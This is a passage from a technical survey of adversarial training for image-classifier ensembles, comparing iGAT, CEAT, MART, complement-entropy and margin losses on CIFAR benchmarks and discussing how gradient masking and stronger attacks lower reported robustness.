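Boosting depends on networks learning something useful from hard examples, which experiments with single networks suggest they often can't do under adversarial training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* describes tests on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images that networks most often got wrong during training. Ordinary training on these images alone gave a clean accuracy of 77.60%, almost as high as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images gave a robust accuracy of 8.68%, worse than guessing, compared with 39.56% for the easiest.

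Removing the hardest 10,000 examples from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing the easiest 10,000 instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

The likely explanation is memorisation. Adversarially trained networks could classify nearly all of the 5,000 hardest images correctly under attack if those images were in the training set, and almost none of them otherwise. This limits the practical value of the boosting theorems, which guarantee accuracy only on training images. A network could satisfy the weak-learning condition by memorising the most heavily weighted images without getting better on new ones.

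Some hard examples are worth keeping in the training set. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, robust test error rose late in training as the network began to fit the hardest images, but adding harder images still helped if training stopped early enough. An image's difficulty hardly depended on the network's architecture. If the same images are hard for every member, a designer gains little by moving them from one member to another. Assigning perturbations to particular members is more promising, because a perturbation that fools the ensemble may still leave some members close to the right answer.

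### iGAT's two allocation rules

Deng and Mu designed iGAT as an addition to existing ensemble defences. It works on perturbations made against the whole ensemble:

1. Train the members with an existing method such as ADP or DVERGE, or start from members that have already had this training.
2. Run PGD on the ensemble's combined output, which gives one altered version of each training image.
3. Rank the members by the probability they give to the true class of the altered image.
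4. Assign the image to one member, using the hard or the soft rule below.
5. Update the members on the original method's loss, plus the cross-entropy of each member on its assigned images and a penalty on confident wrong-class scores.

The hard rule always picks the member with the highest true-class score. The soft rule picks at random, with probabilities that halve at each step down the ranking. If member $i$ has rank $r_i$ among $N$ members, where rank 1 is the best, its probability is

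$$p_i = \frac{2^{N-r_i}}{2^N-1}$$

With three members, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, or about 57%, 29% and 14%. Suppose the members give the true class scores of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05. The algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1 and assigns the image to the first member if the number is at most 0.571, the second if it is between 0.571 and 0.857, and the third otherwise. Only the order of the scores matters, so scores of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29 would give the same probabilities.

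With eight members, the soft rule gives an image to its top-ranked member half the time, to one of the top four 94% of the time, and to the lowest-ranked 0.4% of the time. A member that ranked last on every CIFAR-10 training image would receive about 200 of the 50,000 under the soft rule and none under the hard rule. But the ranking differs between images, and every member still trains on the original method's loss.

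### iGAT's results

Deng and Mu applied iGAT with the soft rule to four of the eight-member ensembles described earlier. These are the robust accuracies with the averaging combiner, in per cent, before and after adding iGAT, as means of five runs:

| Original method | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 39.63 → 46.27 | 35.53 → 40.36 | 20.97 → 22.23 | 17.37 → 17.88 |
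| DVERGE | 41.39 → 42.53 | 39.20 → 39.48 | 20.04 → 23.20 | 17.27 → 18.59 |
| SoE | 38.54 → 40.58 | 32.68 → 34.50 | 20.54 → 21.89 | 15.90 → 16.16 |
| CLDL | 45.32 → 45.45 | 37.04 → 37.14 | 18.47 → 18.78 | 15.52 → 14.36 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 17% is a relative figure. It comes from ADP under PGD on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose 6.6 percentage points, from 39.63% to 46.27%. Most of the other gains are much smaller. Under AutoAttack, DVERGE gained only 0.28 points on CIFAR-10, and the average gain across the four methods was 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100, where CLDL lost more than a point.

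ADP's gain on CIFAR-10 seems real. It was between 4.1 and 5.2 points under AutoAttack at every budget from 2/255 to 10/255. Deng and Mu suggest that ADP's penalty leads each member to specialise in some classes and neglect others, and that the new training examples partly correct this. ADP's low starting point can't fully explain the gain, since SoE started lower and gained less.

### The allocation ablation

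To isolate the effect of the allocation rule, Deng and Mu varied it while keeping the rest of iGAT the same. They ran this test only for ADP on CIFAR-10 and only under PGD:

| Who gets each altered image | Penalty on wrong-class scores | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No iGAT | No | 39.63% |
| The member with the lowest true-class score | Yes | 41.31% |
| A random member | Yes | 42.60% |
| The member with the highest true-class score (hard rule) | Yes | 44.21% |
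| Mostly the higher-ranked members (soft rule) | Yes | 46.25% |
| Mostly the higher-ranked members (soft rule) | No | 42.32% |

Sending images to the weakest member was the worst allocation, although it was still better than leaving iGAT out. The soft rule beat random allocation by 3.65 points, and removing the penalty lowered the score by 3.93. If the two effects were independent, random allocation without the penalty would score about 38.7%, less than ADP achieves with no extra training. Either randomly assigned adversarial examples don't help without the penalty, or the rule and the penalty each help more when the other is present. The ablation didn't test random allocation without the penalty, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

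One reason to choose the best member is that, when the ensemble averages its members' scores, a smaller change to a member that already does well can correct the error. In the earlier example, with true-class scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, the total must rise by 0.25 for the ensemble to be right. Raising one of the better members from 0.6 to 0.85 would be enough, and so would raising the weak member from 0.05 to 0.30. The better member's logit gap would have to change by 1.33, and the weak member's by 2.10.

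The rule can also help the weak member. ResNet-20 is a small network, and a member may only memorise an image that is far too hard for it. Sending that image elsewhere lets the member learn from images it can nearly classify. Members are ranked separately for each image, so one that is weak on one image may be the best on another. Deng and Mu also chose the rule because their error theorem requires members that are right with high scores.

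A drawback of the rule is that it doesn't correct the third member's score of 0.95 for the wrong class. iGAT uses the penalty to address that. Relying on one strong member is also risky, because an attack on the average concentrates on members that still favour the true class. The hard rule increases this reliance most, which may partly explain why the soft rule did better.

Deng and Mu also measured the best member's score for the true class on attacked images that the ensemble still misclassified. With iGAT, this score rose from 0.264 to 0.291 for ADP, from 0.231 to 0.240 for DVERGE and from 0.235 to 0.241 for CLDL. The changes are in the intended direction but small. ADP had the largest increase and also gained the most accuracy.

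### CEAT and disagreement between the other members

*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced CEAT, which trains every member on every image but weights the images differently for each member. Suppose the members are $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $b$ classifies an image correctly and $c$ does not, $a$ has the deciding vote, so CEAT gives that image more weight when it trains $a$.

Let $\tilde x$ be an image altered by an attack on the whole ensemble, and let $h_b$ and $h_c$ be the probabilities that $b$ and $c$ give to the true class. The loss for member $a$ is

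$$\ell(f_a(\tilde x),y) + \lambda\,e^{\lambda|h_b(x)-h_c(x)|}\,\|f_a(x)-y\|^2 + \mu\,e^{\mu|h_b(\tilde x)-h_c(\tilde x)|}\,\|f_a(\tilde x)-f_a(x)\|^2$$

where $y$ in the second term stands for a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second pulls the prediction on the unaltered image towards the true label. The third penalises any difference between the predictions on the altered and unaltered images. The exponential factors strengthen the last two terms when $b$ and $c$ disagree. With $\mu=5$, true-class scores of 0.7 and 0.1 on the altered image make the third term 20 times as strong as it would be if $b$ and $c$ agreed.

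Li and colleagues first tried splitting the images by whether the other two members agreed on them. Training slowed down, which they blamed on the abrupt change in the loss, so they switched to the continuous weight.

The reasoning about a deciding vote doesn't fully apply to CEAT, because the finished ensemble averages probabilities instead of counting votes. With two classes, if $b$ and $c$ both assign the true class a probability of 0.45, member $a$ can still make the ensemble right by assigning it 0.65. But the rule gives this image no extra weight, because $b$ and $c$ agree exactly. It therefore misses images that the other members all get wrong by a small margin.

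The main tests used three ResNet-20 members and a budget of 0.031, which is almost exactly 8/255. The results are robust accuracies in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 45.98 | 36.05 | 21.18 | 15.81 |
| GAL | 42.56 | 34.70 | 21.91 | 15.96 |
| TRS | 45.74 | 39.06 | 23.66 | 18.11 |
| DVERGE | 48.72 | 44.27 | 22.80 | 18.88 |
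| LAFED | 49.24 | 46.04 | 25.12 | 21.53 |
| FASTEN | 51.44 | 47.71 | 26.06 | 22.32 |
| CEAT, $\lambda=5$, $\mu=1$ | 52.07 | 46.74 | 29.17 | 24.16 |
| CEAT, $\lambda=1$, $\mu=5$ | 59.25 | 51.75 | 32.18 | 27.72 |

With the second pair of settings, CEAT beat FASTEN on CIFAR-10 by 7.8 points under PGD and 4.0 under AutoAttack. Ensembles of four ResNet-20 members and ensembles of three members with different depths both reached about 53% under AutoAttack.

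The ablation on CIFAR-10 gives a different picture of where the lead comes from:

| Training of the three members | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training on attacks against the ensemble | 56.36% |
| Adding the third term, without the disagreement weight | 59.74% |
| Adding the third term, with the disagreement weight | 60.48% |
| Adding the second and third terms, without the disagreement weights | 58.43% |
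| Full CEAT | 59.25% |

The plain ensemble has no diversity penalty and no rule for allocating examples, yet it reached 56.36%, compared with 51.44% for the best earlier method. That difference makes up 4.9 points of CEAT's 7.8-point lead. The disagreement weight, the new idea, added only 0.74 points without the second term and 0.82 points with it. The rest of the gain came from penalising changes in a member's prediction under attack, which a designer could do equally well for a single network.

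The ablation doesn't include AutoAttack, so the small contribution of the disagreement weight may not hold under stronger attacks. In a separate test, raising $\mu$ improved accuracy under PGD but slightly lowered it under AutoAttack. Since $\mu$ controls both the overall strength of the third term and the effect of disagreement, that test can't separate their effects.

Li and colleagues also added their weighted terms to the six earlier methods. All six improved under AutoAttack, with gains ranging from 0.9 points for FASTEN to 9.5 for GAL. Under PGD, however, the best of the six combinations reached 52.57%, below the plain ensemble.

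The plain ensemble's result also matters for iGAT, whose best accuracy under PGD was 46.27% with eight members of the same architecture. The two sets of tests aren't directly comparable, since ADP alone scored 45.98% in one and 39.63% in the other. But Deng and Mu's ablation doesn't include a version in which every member trains on every altered image. They timed such a version, which took 5.63 seconds per 1,000 images instead of 5.42, but didn't report its accuracy.

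## Penalties on confident wrong-class scores

iGAT's allocation rule seldom trains a member on images that it gets confidently wrong, so Deng and Mu add a penalty to correct such members. Earlier methods for single networks had similar terms, and MRBoost has one in its loss.

### The penalty in iGAT

For an image $x$, Deng and Mu add the penalty

$$L_R = \begin{cases}-\log(1-m) & \text{if the ensemble misclassifies } x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad m=\max_{c}\,\max_{i}\,h^i_c(x)$$

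where $m$ is the highest score that any member gives any class. The penalty is 0.69 at $m=0.5$, 2.30 at $m=0.9$ and 4.61 at $m=0.99$. It applies to the unaltered training images as well as the versions altered by PGD, and it acts on whichever member has the highest score, regardless of which member the allocation rule chose.

The complete loss weights the members' cross-entropy on their assigned images by $\alpha$ and the penalty by $\beta$. Deng and Mu set $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=10$ for ADP, DVERGE and CLDL, and $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0.5$ for SoE. $\beta$ is always twice $\alpha$, but each member's cross-entropy is an average over its own share of the altered images, while the penalty is an average over all the images, altered and unaltered. If $N$ members have equal shares, an altered image's cross-entropy therefore has $N$ times the weight of its penalty.

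### What the gradient does

Suppose $m$ is one member's score for a wrong class $k$, and $p_j$ is the same member's score for any other class $j$. The gradient with respect to that member's logits is

$$\frac{\partial L_R}{\partial z_k} = m, \qquad \frac{\partial L_R}{\partial z_j} = -\frac{m\,p_j}{1-m} \quad (j\ne k)$$

Training therefore pushes the logit of class $k$ down with strength $m$, exactly as cross-entropy does. Cross-entropy raises only the true class's logit, but the penalty divides its upward push among all classes other than $k$, in proportion to their scores.

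If a member gives the true class 0.05 and three wrong classes 0.70, 0.20 and 0.05, both losses push the top wrong class down by 0.70. Cross-entropy pushes the true class up by 0.95, but the penalty pushes it up by only 0.12 and pushes the second wrong class up by 0.47. If the image shows a cat and the member classifies it as a dog, the penalty mainly trains the member not to predict dog. With only two classes, the penalty is identical to cross-entropy, because $1-m$ is then the member's score for the true class.

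The penalty gives extra weight only to the single worst error by any member. If one member gives a wrong class 0.95 and another gives a wrong class 0.94, the penalty corrects only the first. It also stops as soon as the ensemble is right. In the earlier example, where two members give the true class 0.6 and a third gives the wrong class 0.95, it stops once the third member's wrong-class score falls below 0.7. The ensemble is then only just right, though a later attack in training can make it err again and bring the penalty back.

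### The true class in the maximum

The printed formula is flawed because it takes the maximum over every class, including the true one. If one member is confidently right while the ensemble is wrong, the highest score may be that member's score for the true class, which the penalty would then lower.

Suppose there are two classes, and three members give the true class scores of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.25. The average is 0.467, so the ensemble is wrong. The highest score is the first member's 0.95, which gives a penalty of 3.00 and pushes that member's true-class logit down by 0.95. The allocation rule is most likely to send the image to the same member, but cross-entropy pushes that logit up by only 0.05, or 0.15 with three times the weight. Together, these updates make the only correct member less certain. If the maximum excluded the true class, $m$ would be the second member's wrong-class score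 of 0.80. The penalty would be 1.61 and would correct the second member instead.

The problem can't arise with the maximum combiner. When that combiner misclassifies an input, a wrong class has the highest score of all, so $m$ is always a wrong-class score.

The formula may simply be a slip in notation. The paper says that the term targets the most incorrectly predicted class, and Deng and Mu's slides describe it as a way to "penalize the most incorrect prediction". Both descriptions imply that the penalty applies to a wrong class, but they don't establish what the released code computes, and the published results depend on that code. Anyone implementing the penalty from the paper should exclude the true class.

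Even if the code follows the printed formula, the flaw probably affects few images. On attacked images that the ensembles misclassified, the best member's true-class score averaged below 0.3. This score was slightly higher with iGAT than without it, so the penalty doesn't seem to have suppressed correct answers overall.

### The ablation

In the ablation on ADP described earlier, removing the penalty lowered accuracy under PGD from 46.25% to 42.32% and clean accuracy from 84.96% to 83.45%. The 3.9-point drop under PGD is larger than the gain from adding all of iGAT to any of the other three methods. Without an ablation for those methods, it's unclear whether the penalty helps them too.

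The experiments did not control for the extra training that the weak member receives. Since the penalty mostly adds weight to one member's worst error, ordinary cross-entropy on the same member and image might work as well. The version of iGAT that sent each image to the weakest member did worse, but it also took the images away from the better members, so it isn't a clean test. The penalty may still have an advantage because it is easier to satisfy, as a small network may be able to become less sure that an image of a cat shows a dog without learning to recognise the cat.

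Attacks that query a model without using its gradients provide some evidence about gradient masking. Under two such attacks, Deng and Mu found that iGAT raised ADP's accuracy from 75.91% to 79.43% under one and from 59.21% to 64.55% under the other. SoE's accuracy fell by a point under one attack and rose by 0.4 points under the other. ADP's gain therefore doesn't seem to come from masking alone, but these tests evaluate iGAT as a whole and can't isolate the penalty's effect.

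### MART

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, had already used almost the same penalty for a single network. Deng and Mu cite that method, misclassification aware adversarial training (MART), as one that flattens the loss surface, but don't connect its penalty with their own.

MART grew out of an experiment on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained an eight-layer network and collected the 13% of training images that it misclassified even without an attack. They also picked an equal number of images that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network several times, treating one of the two groups differently each time:

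- Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed sharply reduced the final robustness. Doing the same to the correctly classified images reduced it only slightly.
- Attacking the misclassified images with FGSM instead of PGD made almost no difference.
- Penalising the difference between the predictions on the altered and unaltered versions improved robustness, and it helped more when applied to the misclassified images.

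They concluded that the loss used on misclassified images matters more than the strength of the attack that alters them. This doesn't directly conflict with the finding that removing the hardest images can raise robust accuracy, because here the images stayed in the training set.

For an image $x$ and its altered version $\hat x$, the MART loss is

$$-\log p_y(\hat x) \;-\; \log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(\hat x)\Big) \;+\; \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),\,p(\hat x)\big)$$

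The first two terms together are the boosted cross-entropy. The second term has the same form as iGAT's penalty, but its maximum explicitly excludes the true class, and it applies to every altered image, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. It has little effect when there is no serious error. If the top wrong class scores 0.05, the term adds only 0.05 to the loss and pushes that class down by the same amount.

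The boosted cross-entropy pushes the top wrong class down twice as hard as ordinary cross-entropy. It also pushes the other wrong classes down if the top one's score is below 0.5, but pushes them up if that score is above 0.5, because the upward push from the second term then outweighs the downward push from the first.

The third term in MART gives more weight to misclassified images. Its factor $1-p_y(x)$ is 0.9 if the true class scores 0.1 on the unaltered image, and 0.1 if it scores 0.9. The factor is a gradual version of the on–off switch in iGAT.

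### Complement objective training

Another approach is to spread a network's wrong-class scores evenly, so that no single wrong class can easily overtake the true one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Complement Objective Training*, measure evenness by the complement entropy. Remove the true class from a prediction over $C$ classes and rescale the other scores to add up to 1:

$$r_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_y}, \qquad H(r) = -\sum_{j\ne y} r_j\log r_j$$

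For each batch, complement objective training (COT) first updates the network to reduce the cross-entropy, then updates it again to increase $H(r)/(C-1)$. The entropy $H(r)$ is highest when the wrong classes all have the same score, $(1-p_y)/(C-1)$. The second update makes training take about 1.6 times as long.

The main robustness test used FGSM on five CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation budget of 0.1. COT reduced their error rates by 4 to 10 percentage points, for example from 62.23% to 52.72% for a 110-layer ResNet. But the attack on the COT networks used the sum of the cross-entropy and complement-entropy gradients. An attacker who only wants to cause an error has no reason to include the complement-entropy gradient. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may work against the cross-entropy gradient, which could partly explain the apparent robustness.

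Their transfer results support this explanation. FGSM examples made for the ordinary networks caused more errors in all five COT networks than the supposedly stronger direct attack did. For the 110-layer ResNet, the error rate was 54.96% under transfer and 52.72% under the direct attack. An attacker with full access can also use the transferred examples, so the direct attack was too weak.

With ten attack steps, the transferred examples caused errors on 80.85% to 86.43% of images. These error rates were only 0.8 to 3.6 points lower than on the ordinary networks the examples were made for, so COT gave little protection even against transfer attacks.

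### Guided complement entropy

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, combined the two COT objectives in a single loss:

$$L_{GCE} = -\,p_y^{\gamma}\;\frac{H(r)}{\log(C-1)}$$

The paper prints the opposite sign, which would reward uneven scores across the wrong classes, but its stated aim of flattening those scores requires the sign given here. The loss is close to its minimum of −1 when the true class scores nearly 1 and the wrong classes split the remainder equally.

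Guided complement entropy (GCE) uses the factor $p_y^\gamma$ to control how strongly training flattens the wrong-class scores. With $\gamma=1/3$, the value used in the robustness tests, the factor is 0.37 when the true class scores 0.05 and 0.97 when it scores 0.9. The flattening is therefore strongest on images that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. iGAT, by contrast, penalizes only errors. The exponent in GCE has to be chosen carefully, since raising it from 1/3 to 1/2 increased the clean error rate on CIFAR-100 from 31.75% to 40.59%.

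GCE helped much less as the attacks became stronger. These are the accuracies of a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.04, in per cent:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | GCE |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.76 | 41.22 |
| Ten-step iterative attack | 0.25 | 19.59 |
| Forty-step PGD | 0.0 | 5.91 |
| Carlini–Wagner (no fixed budget) | 0.0 | 0.8 |

This pattern is typical of gradient masking. Another sign is that accuracy under an iterative attack with momentum fell only from 15.44% at a budget of 0.04 to 12.69% at 0.2. The larger budget allows every pixel value to change by up to a fifth of its range, so a working attack should have lowered accuracy much further.

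Chen and colleagues also used GCE for the weight updates in adversarial training, but still generated the attacks with cross-entropy. Accuracy under PGD at 0.04 was 41.57%, compared with 41.50% for ordinary adversarial training, so flattening the scores made almost no difference when the network trained on attacked images.

### Margin cross-entropy

Zhang and colleagues derived the loss in MRBoost from the margin between the true class and each wrong class. For a wrong class $k$, the margin cross-entropy (MCE) adds the cross-entropy of the negated logits:

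$$\ell_{MCE}(z,y,k) = -\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} \;-\; \log\frac{e^{-z_k}}{\sum_j e^{-z_j}}$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. Negating the logits reverses their order, so the second term is small when class $k$ has one of the lowest logits. In practice, Zhang and colleagues average the second term over all wrong classes and run PGD on the resulting loss. An epoch of adversarial training with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 72 seconds with MCE and 71 without it.

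The averaged term pushes the logit of wrong class $j$ down by

$$\frac{1}{C-1}-q_j, \qquad q_j=\frac{e^{-z_j}}{\sum_i e^{-z_i}}$$

A negative value means an upward push. If a wrong class has a high logit, its $q_j$ is close to zero and the downward push is nearly $1/(C-1)$. Wrong classes with very low logits have a large $q_j$ and move up. The term is lowest when all the wrong classes have equal logits and the true class is far above them. MCE therefore flattens the wrong-class scores too, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to widen the margin.

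They added MCE to five methods for training a single, much larger network, WideResNet-34-10. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, before and after the change:

| Method | Twenty-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 54.12 → 55.40 | 50.13 → 52.07 |
| TRADES | 54.97 → 56.23 | 51.92 → 52.40 |
| MART | 55.75 → 56.31 | 50.85 → 52.81 |
| GAIR | 58.99 → 61.79 | 44.04 → 44.22 |
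| AWP | 57.37 → 58.40 | 53.67 → 54.69 |

TRADES penalises changes in the prediction under attack, GAIR gives the training images different weights, and AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs. MCE improved the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training more under AutoAttack than under PGD, which is the opposite of what masking would produce. It raised GAIR's accuracy by 2.8 points under PGD but only 0.2 under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated the improvement. GAIR was already the least robust of the five methods under AutoAttack.

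The MART row also roughly compares penalising only the worst wrong class with penalising all of them, because MCE replaced the boosted cross-entropy. The gain was 0.6 points under PGD and 2.0 under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues also changed MART's third term, so the loss on wrong classes may not account for the whole difference. The original MART beat ordinary adversarial training by 1.6 points under PGD but only 0.7 under AutoAttack.

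A separate test with ResNet-18 compared ways of choosing the wrong class in MCE:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| All the wrong classes | 82.06% | 50.95% |
| One wrong class at random | 82.24% | 50.77% |
| Only the worst wrong class | 68.86% | 44.54% |
| Twice the ordinary cross-entropy | 81.62% | 50.87% |

The first row seems to be a copying error. Both of its figures match those of adversarial training without MCE in the paper's main results, where MCE with all the wrong classes scored 81.13% and 51.86%. If the row were correct, MCE would be no better than doubling the ordinary loss. The first round of MRBoost, which trains one network with MCE, reached 51.8% to 51.9%, so 51.86% is more plausible. If that figure is right, MCE gained about one point.

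With either figure, using only the worst wrong class was more than six points worse under PGD. This result may not apply to iGAT and MART, which also target the worst class, because their penalties fade as the wrong-class score falls and MCE's doesn't. Suppose a network gives the true class 0.97 and three wrong classes 0.02, 0.005 and 0.005. MART's extra term pushes the top wrong class down by 0.02. The second MCE term, applied only to that class, pushes it down by 0.89, so training keeps making large changes to the network in response to an image it already classifies well.

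Zhang and colleagues also checked MCE for masking by running PGD on the MCE loss instead of ordinary cross-entropy. The ResNet-18 still had 51.19% accuracy, within one percentage point of its result under ordinary PGD.

### Which scores the losses press, and when

The formulas can be compared on the member described above, which gives the true class 0.05 and three wrong classes 0.70, 0.20 and 0.05. A plus sign means that training raises the logit, and a minus sign means that it lowers it:

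| Loss term | True class (0.05) | Wrong class (0.70) | Wrong class (0.20) | Wrong class (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.95 | −0.70 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| iGAT's penalty, or MART's second term | +0.12 | −0.70 | +0.47 | +0.12 |
| COT's complement entropy | 0 | −0.10 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| GCE, $\gamma=1/3$ | +0.08 | −0.15 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Second term of MCE, averaged | +0.43 | −0.30 | −0.23 | +0.10 |

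The direction of each term's effect is more informative than its size, since a designer can give any term more weight. All the terms lower the top wrong class's score, but of those added to cross-entropy, only MCE also lowers the runner-up's. The complement entropy doesn't affect the true class's score, so COT depends on its separate cross-entropy update to learn the right answer. GCE has no such update, and its pull towards the true class is weak when the network is badly wrong.

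The losses also act under different conditions. iGAT's penalty applies only when the ensemble as a whole misclassifies an input, while MART's extra term grows smoothly with the top wrong-class score. GCE becomes stronger as the true-class score rises. COT and MCE keep flattening the wrong-class scores even after the network is confidently correct.

Flat wrong-class scores can mask a network's weakness by hindering PGD, because they pull the attack towards all the wrong classes at once. AutoAttack's targeted attack avoids this problem. The risk of masking is highest for COT and GCE, which flatten scores on unaltered images and don't train on attacked ones. MCE also flattens scores but trains on attacked images, and its gains held up under AutoAttack, which suggests that this training matters more than the flattening. iGAT and MART also train on attacked images, so their risk is lower, but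 the ablation of iGAT's penalty under PGD alone can't rule out masking.

### The tension with ADP

A penalty on a member's highest wrong-class score works against ADP, which Pang and colleagues designed to make members concentrate their wrong-class scores on different classes.

iGAT avoids much of the conflict because its penalty applies only when the ensemble errs. In the earlier example with four classes, an attack leaves each of three members with 0.3 on the true class and 0.7 on a different wrong class. Every member is wrong, but their average is right, so iGAT's penalty is zero. MART's second term, applied to each member separately, would add 1.20 to each member's loss and push the members away from the arrangement that protects the ensemble.

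ADP may even make iGAT's penalty more effective when the ensemble does err. If a member gives one wrong class 0.70, the true class 0.28 and two other classes 0.01 each, 93% of the upward push goes to the true class, compared with 17% in the example with a second wrong class at 0.20. This could be one reason why iGAT helped ADP more than it helped the other methods on CIFAR-10, although Deng and Mu didn't test it.

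Losses that flatten each member's wrong-class scores conflict with ADP more directly, because completely flat scores would reduce ADP's determinant to zero. A designer could avoid this by applying the complement entropy to the ensemble's average prediction instead of to each member's, as ADP does with its own entropy term.

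## How strong attacks change the reported results

Several ensemble defences lost much of their reported robustness under stronger attacks, and ADP lost all of it. Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the defence, and a weak attack can fail in more ways against an ensemble than against a single network.

### Gradient masking in ensembles

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, describe a defence as masking its gradients if the gradient at an input doesn't point usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient misses them. Besides the rounding to zero described earlier, masking can occur in an ensemble because the members' gradients cancel or because the combiner blocks them.

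Suppose three linear members each give the true class a probability of 0.6 in a two-class problem. Suppose also that their gradients have equal length and lie 120 degrees apart, the arrangement GAL favours for three members. The gradients sum to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow from the original image. A random start gives it a direction, though possibly a poor one.

The ensemble is still vulnerable. Suppose that moving one unit in a member's worst direction lowers its logit gap by 1. If the attacker moves three units in the direction that lowers the second and third members' scores together, the true-class scores become 0.97, 0.25 and 0.25. Their average is 0.49, so the ensemble is wrong. If the attacker moves in the worst direction for only one member, the average never falls below 0.59, because the other two members' true-class scores rise. An attack aimed at one member would therefore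 make this ensemble look robust at any perturbation size.

Masking is also the reason to test a defence with attacks that don't use its gradients. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, point out that a classifier's security against an attacker with full access doesn't imply security against one with less, as it would in cryptography, because the attacker with full access may rely on a misleading gradient. They tested nine defences with attackers who queried the defence for labels, trained a substitute network on those labels and attacked the substitute. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network.

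Black-box tests can fail too. Masking can defeat attacks that rely on output scores, and attacks that use only the predicted label may do poorly against randomised models. A defence that resists one kind of attack therefore still needs testing with the others.

### Combining weak defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. The three combinations were feature squeezing, a set of specialist classifiers plus a generalist, and three attack detectors that other researchers had developed separately. They tested each combination against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the attack around it. Earlier tests of these defences had used static attackers, who don't know that a defence is in place.

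Feature squeezing runs the same network on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the three predictions differ too much. The two kinds of processing should complement each other, because reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. Feature squeezing's developers had reported a detection accuracy of 99.74% against static attackers.

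He and colleagues sampled 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and kept those that the network classified correctly. They then looked for small changes that caused an error even after squeezing. These are the average Euclidean distances their attack needed:

| Processing | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | 1.29 | 0.205 |

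The attack succeeded on every image with either kind of processing. Smoothing gave no protection. Reducing the colours made the attack harder, but a distance of 0.945 is only about half of the 1.74 that a pixel budget of 8/255 allows on a CIFAR image.

The full detector, which combined the two, was not much stronger than colour reduction alone. Fooling the three separate detectors together took little more distortion than fooling the strongest one. He et al. also found that adaptive adversarial examples transferred between defences, which may explain why combining them helped so little. These results are only indirect evidence about ensembles trained to be diverse, because none of these defences trained its parts to have different weaknesses.

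### ADP without adversarial training

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, including ADP. Guo and colleagues later also found that ADP had no robustness when its members trained only on unaltered images. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, such an ensemble was 23.1% accurate under the one-step FGSM attack and 0.0% under ten steps of PGD.

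These results are for ADP used as the only defence. When Guo and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.17%. Most of that robustness presumably comes from the adversarial training, so the attack results don't show whether ADP's penalty adds any.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* proposed a defence that uses a single network as an ensemble. The network processes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, has a classifier on each of several layers, and combines the classifiers' logits with CrossMax. The paper reported a robust accuracy of up to 72% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. It also showed that attacks on the network produced recognisable features of the target class, which often happens with robust networks.

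Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its released code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset at a budget of 8/255. They repeated each test ten times because the defence adds random noise. These are the mean accuracies, in per cent, as they improved the attack:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
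| PGD on a copy that averages the logits | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Also averaging the gradient over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With further tuning and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the largest drop came when the attacker replaced CrossMax with a plain average to compute the attack, then submitted the altered images to the real defence, which still used CrossMax. CrossMax had therefore mainly hidden the gradient and given little protection of its own. It probably hid the gradient because it returns only the third-highest adjusted score for each class, so the gradient depends on a few layers at a time, and these can change from one step to the next.

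A simple test would have shown that the attack in the original evaluation was too weak. Zhang and colleagues used a test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which replaces the final layer of a network and retrains it so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should find all of these examples, but the original evaluation passed the test only 60% of the time.

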